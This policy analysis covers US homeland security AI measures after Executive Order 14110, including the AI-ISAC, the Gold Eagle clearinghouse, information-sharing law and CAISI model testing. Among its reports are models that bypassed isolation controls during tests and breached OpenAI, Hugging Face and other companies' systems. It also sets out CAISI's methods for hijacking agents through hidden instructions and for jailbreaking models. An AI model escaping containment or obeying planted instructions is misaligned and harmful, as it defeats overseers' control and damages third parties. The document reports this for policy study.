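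Executive Order 14110 told DHS what to produce and usually set a deadline, so outsiders could tell if the department was late. The AI Action Plan often names an agency to lead a task but sets no deadline. It set none for the AI-ISAC, for example, so the center can't be called overdue.

White House recommendations can still influence agencies, since agency heads serve the president and he can turn a recommendation into an order. Trump signed three executive orders at the plan's launch to put parts of it into effect, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The orders covered data center permits, AI exports and political bias in the AI that the government buys. None of them set up the AI-ISAC. The homeland security provisions were also a small part of the plan. Curl, who sorted the plan's actions by agency, counted roughly 125 to 150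 in total.

### How the plan compares with Executive Order 14110

The table compares the plan's main homeland security provisions with the tasks in Biden's order. "No counterpart" marks either a function the plan added or one it left out.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing | No dedicated center | DHS to set up an AI-ISAC | No counterpart in the order |
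| Guidance for companies | DHS safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators, then steps to make them mandatory | DHS guidance on fixing flaws in AI systems and countering attackers' use of AI | Changed function |
| Incident response | Advice from the AI Safety and Security Board | CISA to update its response playbooks; CAISI to work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams | Changed function |
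| AI risk in each infrastructure sector | Yearly assessments | No yearly assessments | No counterpart in the plan |
| Rivals' AI systems in US infrastructure | No specific task | CAISI to look for back doors and other malicious behavior, with national security agencies | No counterpart in the order |
| AI tools for finding software flaws | Pilot projects at DHS and the Defense Department | General support for AI in cyber defense | No direct counterpart in the plan |
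| Biosecurity: DNA orders | Federal funding tied to screening; DHS to test the screening | Federal funding tied to screening, with enforcement | Same function, without DHS's testing role |
| CBRN threats | DHS report to the president | CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks | Changed function |
| Model evaluation | Companies to report test results to Commerce; Energy to build testing tools | CAISI to test models in partnership with developers | Changed function |
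| Advice from outside experts | AI Safety and Security Board | No successor | No counterpart in the plan |

DNA screening is the only earlier policy that the plan clearly brought back. The lead on weapons and model testing went to CAISI in the Commerce Department. DHS kept the lead on threat sharing and on guidance for companies, and had a supporting role in helping AI developers protect their technology from theft and sabotage, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

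For infrastructure, the plan's most important omission is the yearly sector assessment. An ISAC shares information about attacks and weaknesses that someone has already found, while a sector assessment also covers failures that haven't happened yet. A working AI-ISAC could improve the assessments by supplying the data on attack frequency that agencies lacked in 2024, but it couldn't replace them.

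The guidance task is also narrower than the old one. DHS's April 2024 guidelines covered AI tools that malfunction without any attacker, whereas the plan asked DHS for guidance on vulnerabilities and hackers. The plan did touch on malfunctions in a passage, quoted by CyberScoop, recommending that AI systems in safety-critical or homeland security uses be able to "detect performance shifts", meaning changes in how well they work. But this general principle gives a water utility much less help than the 2024 guidelines did.

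### What happened to the guidance and incident response provisions

CISA has partly carried out the guidance recommendation. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, CISA now advises companies on how to handle the growing number of software flaws that AI finds. It recommends that they automate the ranking of those flaws wherever possible.

CISA's advice on ranking deals with using AI to find flaws in any software. The plan also called for guidance on flaws in AI systems themselves, which can need different remedies. A software company can often patch a coding error, but if an attacker has corrupted a model's training data, the developer may have to retrain the model, and the utility using it can't do that alone.

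The playbooks are CISA's step-by-step instructions for responding to a cyberattack. In an ordinary attack, responders might disconnect an infected computer and restore it from a backup. If an AI system has been manipulated, they would also have to find out whether the backup contains the same corrupted model and decide whether to call in the developer. It is unclear whether CISA has revised the playbooks to cover such cases.

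Congress separately ordered CISA to write a rule requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which has been under review at the White House since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

One of the three subcommittees of Trump's AI task force also covers incident reporting and response. On November 12, task force members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. They also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. Reuters described possible approaches, and no decision had been made.

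### What the AI-ISAC would do

An ISAC is a hub through which organizations facing similar threats exchange warnings. Finance, water and health care each have one. Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are using AI-generated phone calls to trick its staff into revealing passwords. It reports the calls to its ISAC, where analysts can compare them with reports from other members, remove the bank's name and send everyone a description of the method. Other banks can then warn their staff before the criminals reach them. The ISAC can also brief the government and pass government warnings to its members.

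The AI Action Plan put DHS in charge of establishing the AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. They were to promote sharing of AI security threat information across all infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and would probably cover sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models.

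DHS could contribute its existing work with infrastructure operators and CAISI its knowledge of how the most advanced models behaved, while the national cyber director could resolve disagreements among agencies. But the plan did not settle the balance between government and industry. IT-ISAC, the existing center for the information technology industry, serves its members, who might be more willing to admit a weakness to one another than to a body under DHS control.

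### Progress since July 2025

The last detailed public account of the AI-ISAC dates from February 3, 2026, more than six months after the plan. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity and now its acting director, discussed it at a technology industry conference in Washington. He said the administration was "absolutely committed" to supporting the industry and wanted to get the relationship right. Afterwards he told reporters there was no timeline.

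Andersen said, "It's a pre-decisional memo right now," according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Government officials write pre-decisional documents to help their superiors make a choice, so the contents can still change. He said there were "a couple of different options", which he did not describe, and that the most important task was balancing government and industry leadership.

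He also said the pace was slow because officials did not want to duplicate what private groups were already doing and worried that a badly designed center would lead the AI industry to set up "a separate, parallel group". Both concerns are sensible, but after six months agencies had apparently not settled who would run the center, which is one of the first things a company would want to know before joining.

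There is no known announcement since then that the AI-ISAC has opened or that the administration has dropped it. This is weak evidence either way, because officials could be designing the center without publicizing it. DHS gave infrastructure companies few public details about the replacement for CIPAC in early 2026, then established ANCHOR-CI that July. But the AI-ISAC is very unlikely to be in full operation, because it would need hundreds of companies to know about it and send it reports.

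### Was a new center necessary?

Soon after the plan's release, IT-ISAC argued that the government didn't need a separate center for AI threats. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that there are no separate ISACs for phishing or customized malware. An ISAC is useful partly because its analysts look at all the threats to its members together and tell them which to deal with first, which a center that covered only AI threats could not do.

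IT-ISAC also argued that the government could immediately share what it knew about AI threats through channels that companies already trusted. Its own members regularly discussed AI threats, and the sector ISACs exchanged information through a national council. Each ISAC could also adapt advice to its members, since an AI-written email poses different problems for a hospital than for a power company.

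IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because a new center could compete with it for members and government attention. But IT-ISAC's argument is persuasive for attacks that use AI to do familiar things faster. The proposal for a new center also looked odd while CISA was cutting support for the ISAC that serves state and local governments.

The case for a new center is stronger when the AI developer holds the evidence. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into doing 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign through its own monitoring, while a company under attack might have seen only an unusually fast intruder. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, cited the incident in arguing that AI companies needed to be part of robust information-sharing arrangements.

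Incidents inside AI companies fit the existing system even less well. OpenAI said that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An existing ISAC could circulate a warning about this, but its usual methods depend on identifying an outside attacker's tools and habits, and here the intrusion came from OpenAI's own models.

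Some researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the AI-ISAC for a different reason. Shaun Ee thought better information sharing and secure design could help AI developers avoid repeating the traditional software industry's years of putting features ahead of security.

Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cyber coordinator, was less sure that AI threats would be different enough to need new channels. In July 2026, he told CyberScoop that "phishing is still phishing" might turn out to be right, or that AI might change phishing fundamentally (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). He thought the government could probably reuse some existing channels.

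A group for AI developers inside an existing ISAC might have been a reasonable compromise. It would have avoided building a new organization, and DHS could have expanded it if AI threats turned out to need separate treatment. That option becomes less attractive if the government makes AI a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to do this, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. An AI sector could have its own ISAC, as finance and health care do.

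### The June 2026 order and Gold Eagle

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration still opposed "overly burdensome regulation" of AI, but it also recognized that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. Unlike the AI Action Plan, the order set deadlines, mostly of 30 days. Its main tasks were:

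- CISA had to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian government systems. It also had to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
- The Treasury had to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.
- OMB had to look for existing grant money that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities.
- The Treasury, Defense Department and DHS had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to powerful models.
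- The attorney general had to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

CISA acted on the first task within days, issuing a directive that gives federal civilian agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, Bureaucracy Times reported. The directive does not bind private companies.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14. That was 12 days after the order's deadline, although officials said it had already started work. Gold Eagle deals with duplicate reports of software flaws, a problem that AI has made much worse. If three companies use AI models to examine the same open-source software and all find the same flaw, then without coordination the few volunteers who maintain the software may have to check three reports while other serious flaws wait.

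Gold Eagle is supposed to collect those reports, confirm that the flaws are real and merge duplicates. Engineers from government and industry then decide how urgent each flaw is and help fix it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The last step is to get the patch to the organizations that need it. Until then, administrators have to keep the details from leaking, because a list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker. Taking part is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

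Gold Eagle is far broader than DHS's software pilot under Executive Order 14110, because it covers private companies and open-source software as well as government systems. It is a rare case of a function returning in a more ambitious form, though under another department.

The order gave the Treasury the lead, in consultation with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The Treasury's usual role covers financial services, but not water, energy or health care. CISA, which is part of DHS, fills some of that gap. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle works within VINCE, a platform for reporting and disclosing vulnerabilities that CISA contributes and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates. DHS therefore does a good deal of the practical work, although the Treasury is in charge.

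In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) promised to use existing authorities and resources to patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the promises overblown but believed the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That would be useful even if Gold Eagle fixed no flaws itself, because flaws are quickly becoming easier to find, and a small utility with two technicians still has to choose which ones to deal with each week.

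### Does Gold Eagle replace the AI-ISAC?

Executive Order 14409 does not mention the AI-ISAC, and no official is known to have publicly explained how the two relate. The work assigned under the order partly overlaps with the AI-ISAC's.

| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Recommendation in the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
| Lead | DHS | Treasury |
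| Main subject | AI security threats across infrastructure sectors | Software vulnerabilities, especially those AI finds |
| Main result | Warnings and analysis for members | Verified flaws and patches |
| Status in December 2026 | No known launch | Operating since July 2026 |

On paper, Gold Eagle supplements the AI-ISAC. If criminals start using an AI agent to break into hospitals, Gold Eagle can help fix the flaw that let them in. It is not designed to tell other hospitals who the criminals are, how they choose their targets or what they do once inside. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* also says companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels.

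Gold Eagle may well have delayed the AI-ISAC. Both need CISA's staff and the cooperation of the same AI companies, and only Gold Eagle had a deadline from the president. Gold Eagle also took over vulnerability sharing, one of the AI-ISAC's likely subjects, which could make a second center seem less urgent. But there is no direct evidence of a delay, and the AI-ISAC had been moving slowly for months before anyone ordered a clearinghouse.

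Gold Eagle does not seem to have made the AI-ISAC's main function unnecessary. At the AI task force's November meeting, four months after the clearinghouse opened, officials were still looking for ways to get infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks. Encouraging such reports was much of the AI-ISAC's purpose. The administration could eventually give this job to the task force, an existing ISAC or the AI-ISAC itself.

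Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan and caused uncertainty in the market. The clearinghouse fits that description, because the plan had put DHS at the center of information sharing on AI threats, but a year later the main working program belonged to the Treasury.

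### The law that protects companies when they share

Both projects rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015" to distinguish it from the agency CISA. The law authorizes companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. An indicator might be the internet address of an attacker's server, and a defensive measure might be a rule for blocking it.

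The act protects companies from several legal risks of sharing this information, provided they follow its conditions. Without this protection, a customer could sue a bank for sharing records of an attack that contain the customer's personal data, and competitors who agree on a common response could face an antitrust complaint. A regulator might use a company's own report against it, and a journalist could request the report from the government.

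Companies can still share information when the act lapses, but its protections do not cover new activity, as Bureaucracy Times explains. Their lawyers then have to judge each exchange separately, which slows a system that is useful only if it is fast. The first lapse created doubt about companies' participation in ISACs, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025).

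The act originally ran for ten years. Since then, Congress has extended it only for short periods.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 act |
|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force under the original law |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025, to January 30, 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
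| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension, which became law on September 2 |

The second extension applied retroactively to the original expiration date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, another Wiley Rein article. That should help companies that shared information during the lapses, but they could not have counted on it at the time. Trump signed the extension on February 3, the day Andersen gave his update on the AI-ISAC. The administration was trying to design a new sharing center while the main legal protection for sharing was expiring every few months.

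Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the third extension came in a stopgap spending bill. On December 8, House leaders introduced another stopgap that would fund the government until March 19, 2027, and extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Unless Congress passes that bill or another one, the act will lapse for a third time after December 11.

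Most of those involved, including the Trump administration, say they want a longer renewal. The House passed a defense bill in July 2026 that would extend the act through 2035. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that business groups have been pressing Congress to keep a ten-year renewal in the final version, but that a standoff has lasted more than a year. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, who wants any long renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A long renewal may become easier next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the chair.

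The extent of the harm from the lapses is less clear. During the first lapse, officials and executives feared that the government was receiving fewer reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share threat data, said in October 2026 that he had not seen much change. The following month, however, 35 industry groups wrote in a letter that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides".

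Both could be right, because security companies that have exchanged data for years can rely on existing contracts and habits. The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle have to persuade companies to share sensitive information through a new arrangement, and those companies' lawyers are likely to be more cautious. A senior White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal.

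Even a ten-year renewal would leave the act's definitions unchanged, and so would not settle how they apply to AI. In November 2026, GAO reported experts' concerns that the act predated generative AI and that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools. A malicious internet address is plainly a threat indicator, but it is less clear whether the act would protect a developer that reported how its own model had escaped from a test without an outside attacker. Congress could settle this by amending the definitions.

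## Who now tests AI models for national security risks?

The main federal tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that the Biden administration set up under another name. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has also decided which models are good enough at hacking that the government should examine them early. DHS takes part in both efforts but controls neither. Executive Order 14110 asked DHS to examine how AI could help someone attack the country, and testing particular models answers only part of that question.

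### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023 and announced it at an international summit in Britain. The institute wrote guidelines for safe AI and evaluated the security of new models, with help from most of the large American AI companies. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that revoking Executive Order 14110 did not abolish the institute.

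A month after the revocation, the AI Safety Institute's survival was in doubt anyway. News reports said the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, all still on probation, which usually lasts a year in a federal job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, warned that the country would lose its means of spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI. There is no known public count of how many institute employees actually left.

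In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. He had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and said he wanted a "light-touch" approach based on standards. The center's priorities are more commercial than the institute's were. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five priorities: spreading AI through the US economy, helping American AI gain acceptance abroad, tracking competition with China, making US AI secure in use, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not include public safety, which the institute had named alongside national security when it launched its testing task force in 2024.

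The testing changed less than the mission. CAISI kept the task force and the institute's approach of making voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Action Plan also gave it a clearer political mandate.

CAISI's budget is modest. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Lawmakers wrote that "up to" $10 million should expand this work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. House members seeking money for the following year described this as $10 million "allocated" to the center (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)), but "up to" only sets a maximum. The full $10 million would be about 0.5% of NIST's budget. OSTP director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources"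 (FedScoop, 2026).

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI can't order a company to hand over a model. It relies on memorandums of understanding, which are written agreements to cooperate. Under the terms in the March presentation:

- CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release.
- CAISI and the developer share results in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards.
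- The developer waives its terms of service, which lets testers "jailbreak" the model, meaning get around its built-in refusals.

The waiver matters because testers need to test a model's knowledge separately from its safeguards. For example, a tester might ask a model for help with a dangerous step in chemistry, first as an ordinary user to see whether the refusals work, and then with a jailbreak to see how much a determined person could learn if they fail.

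Early access gives the developer time to fix problems before releasing the model. Access after release is also useful, because testers can't find every jailbreak in a few weeks and developers keep changing their products.

CAISI's national security evaluations cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It separately measures general abilities such as software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and tests how easily an attacker can take over an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Some of its tests are private benchmarks that it can access through research agreements with groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio. These are useful because a developer is less likely to have trained its model on the questions. CAISI also has a memorandum with Britain's AI Security Institute.

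The number of companies taking part has grown. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not include every leading developer or provide for public disclosure of the testing. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that more companies joined in early May 2026. Any of them can leave, and the agreements give CAISI no power to stop a company from releasing a model before CAISI has finished testing it.

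### TRAINS and the part DHS plays

A NIST laboratory has no special knowledge of nerve agents or enrichment plants. For that, CAISI turns to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that the institute formed on November 20, 2024, two months before the change of president. The founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

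- the Defense Department, including the NSA and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

CAISI still chairs the group, which had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. Members lend experts and equipment, help design new tests, and jointly run risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. CAISI then passes the findings to national security agencies.

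DHS therefore has two roles in the group, supplying expertise and using the results, but there is little public detail about either. CISA, the only part of DHS that NIST names, has expertise in cybersecurity and infrastructure. DHS's specialists in chemical and biological weapons worked in CWMD, which Congress broke up in April 2026, and it is unclear whether any of them work with TRAINS from their new offices.

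CAISI's March 2026 summary mentions only cyber, chemistry and biology, while the announcement founding TRAINS also included nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The shorter list doesn't prove that the work has shrunk, because the Energy Department could be testing models for nuclear risks in secret. A test for infrastructure risk is harder to imagine, apart from a test of hacking skill. Much of that risk depends on how a particular utility has connected an AI tool to its equipment, which a laboratory test of the model would not reveal.

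### The October 2024 memorandum

TRAINS grew out of National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on AI and national security that Biden issued in October 2024. NIST said the memorandum directed a "whole-of-government approach to AI safety" and presented TRAINS as the way to put that approach into practice. NSM-25 outlasted Executive Order 14110 and remained in force for more than 16 months after Trump took office.

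On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the military's adoption of AI. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the new memorandum as an instruction to the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

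NSPM-11 calls for testing, mainly of the AI that those agencies use themselves. The Defense Department, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for checking such systems. They also had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk and securing the systems, in coordination with DHS, the Energy Department and the Treasury. Another provision directs security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and these partnerships could include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department and does not mention CAISI.

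TRAINS has probably continued despite losing its original mandate. By March 2026, NIST was already presenting the group as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan, which gave it a second basis in policy. But the latest public confirmation that it was active dates from May, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI's best-known public evaluations concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. CAISI published one report on DeepSeek's models in general and another on how they advance Chinese Communist Party narratives. The AI Action Plan had recommended the second kind of study, in which the Commerce Department would check Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. A buyer can learn something from such a study about a model's political reliability, but very little about whether the model could help make a weapon.

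CAISI's work on agent hijacking is closer to a security test. In a hijacking attack, someone hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a shared document. For example, an agent asked to summarize the day's messages might read the hidden text and send a private file to the attacker. According to NIST, the testers studied this safely by building a copy of Google's Workspace office software and using language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. The institute published its first experiments in January 2025 and released improved testing code for others to use.

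CAISI later automated the search for attacks. Many security tests try a fixed set of attacks, which makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. CAISI's system uses an evolutionary search, which tries many attacks, keeps the ones that come closest to working, varies them and tries again. This measures how much effort it takes to break a given model. NIST reported that the system found strong attacks against leading models and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

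That finding is useful to a company choosing a model for an agent. But CAISI shares the results of its work with American developers in confidence, while the AI Action Plan encourages it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Readers of its reports will therefore learn more about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models than about those of the American models most US infrastructure operators are likely to use.

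In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

### The June 2026 order

The order followed a jump in AI models' hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said it had found thousands of such flaws. A draft of Executive Order 14409 had asked developers to give the government early access to such models for up to 90 days, according to Politico reporting cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the maximum to 30 days.

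The process has three steps, according to the text published by the Federal Register. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director consults CISA's director and other officials, then decides based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Second, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Third, the developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will also get the model early and can use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

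The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public launch. If a developer gives only those partners access for a few weeks, the government would have considerably more than a month before the public launch.

The order also changed which agencies are in charge, making the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and DHS (through CISA) jointly responsible for the benchmark and the framework. The Commerce Department, through NIST, was among those they had to consult. This formally gave DHS a more senior position than CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA makes the central decision and CISA's director only advises on it.

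### The Anthropic withdrawal and the launch of GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary cooperation, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a company that serves the public online can't easily separate citizens from foreigners at short notice.

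The legal basis was doubtful. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that this rule fits chatbots poorly. A foreign user has only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the Commerce Department's export bureau had said that potential access doesn't count as an export. The department could in principle have put the models on its control list, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

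Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days. By then the government had influenced another launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but restricted it at the government's request. On July 8, the administration cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

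At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already reported the breach of Hugging Face. These incidents strengthened the case for government testing, but they also showed that testing can do damage if the tester does not isolate the model properly.

The administration finished the access framework within days. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official announced on August 3 that the tests were ready, but gave no details of the measurements or of how agencies would report the results. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly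 define either condition.

This exclusion fits the AI Action Plan's support for open models, but testing before release matters more for those models because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. A developer can still change a closed model after release or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. CAISI can still download and test an open model after its release, as it did with DeepSeek's.

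Around the start of October, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described it as in effect letting the industry police itself. Self-policing is a weaker check than a government test because a company under pressure to launch would be judging its own product. The accord could still be useful for risks that the framework does not cover, if the companies made specific promises and let somebody verify them. Trump announced a new AI task force a few days later.

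### Is this a licensing system?

The order states that nothing in its section on advanced models may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

Conner (2026) nevertheless described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He had explained why in August for the Center for American Progress, where he is vice president for technology policy. He argued that the government's steps together amount to a license, though no single step created one. The government forced two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, a competitor limited its own launch at the government's request, then waited for approval to go further. Conner considers the framework "voluntary" in name only because any developer considering refusing such a request now knows what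 happened to Anthropic.

He was not the first to make this argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, says its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as compulsory preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further, calling the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. An ordinary license at least has published conditions that an applicant can try to meet.

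The denial in the order and Conner's argument can both be correct, because the denial limits only what that section of the order authorizes. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market using export controls, a separate power that the order did not create or restrict. The order therefore does not rule out government action against a company's next model.

Conner offers strong evidence of the pressure but less evidence of the system. His evidence comes from two launches within one month, before the framework existed. One of the companies was already in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department, which had tried to designate it a supply chain risk. That dispute may explain the June 12 action better than any general policy on AI models, though this would do little to reassure other developers. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that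 another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, views the order more favorably and treats the benchmark as the important part. It argues that any sensible mandatory regime would be based on a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous, and it calls such a test a sturdier foundation than Biden's 2023 order. The technical argument is persuasive because the computing threshold in Executive Order 14110 was only a rough guide to what a model could do, and a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one.

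| | Executive Order 14110 reporting | CAISI agreements | 2026 access framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Commerce Department | CAISI, with help from TRAINS | Treasury, Defense Department and DHS; the NSA decides which models qualify |
| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those of developers that sign | Closed models that pass a hacking benchmark |
| What the government gets | Results of the developer's own safety tests | Access to the model before and after release | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
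| Main risks | Broad, including weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber, chemical and biological | Cyber |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No, on paper |
| What the public can see | The threshold | Some evaluations; reports reportedly paused in June 2026 | No official text |
| Status | Ended in January 2025 | Continuing | Complete since August 2026 |

One advantage of the old threshold was that it was public. A developer could calculate whether its next model would be covered, and a critic could argue that the number was too high. People outside the process can't do either with a secret benchmark.

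### What the public cannot see

The benchmark and the threshold are classified, which is reasonable. A public benchmark of hacking skill would show attackers which abilities the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score well on it. These reasons don't explain why the administration has withheld the framework itself, which The Next Web reports is unclassified.

The White House does not plan to release its AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Participating companies get the details, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. Smaller developers that have not joined have to guess what the government would expect from them, as do the hospitals and utilities that are supposed to benefit from the testing.

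The objections have come from several political directions. Londoño (2026) criticized the secrecy for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Conner, from the left, warned that a president could secretly let favored organizations have a powerful model first, or hold up one company's product while approving a rival's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but Conner argues that outsiders would have no way to find out.

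Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished, and a month later Conner was still listing unanswered questions. One was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect CAISI, which works with its British counterpart. The two institutes can't easily compare results if only one is allowed to see the model.

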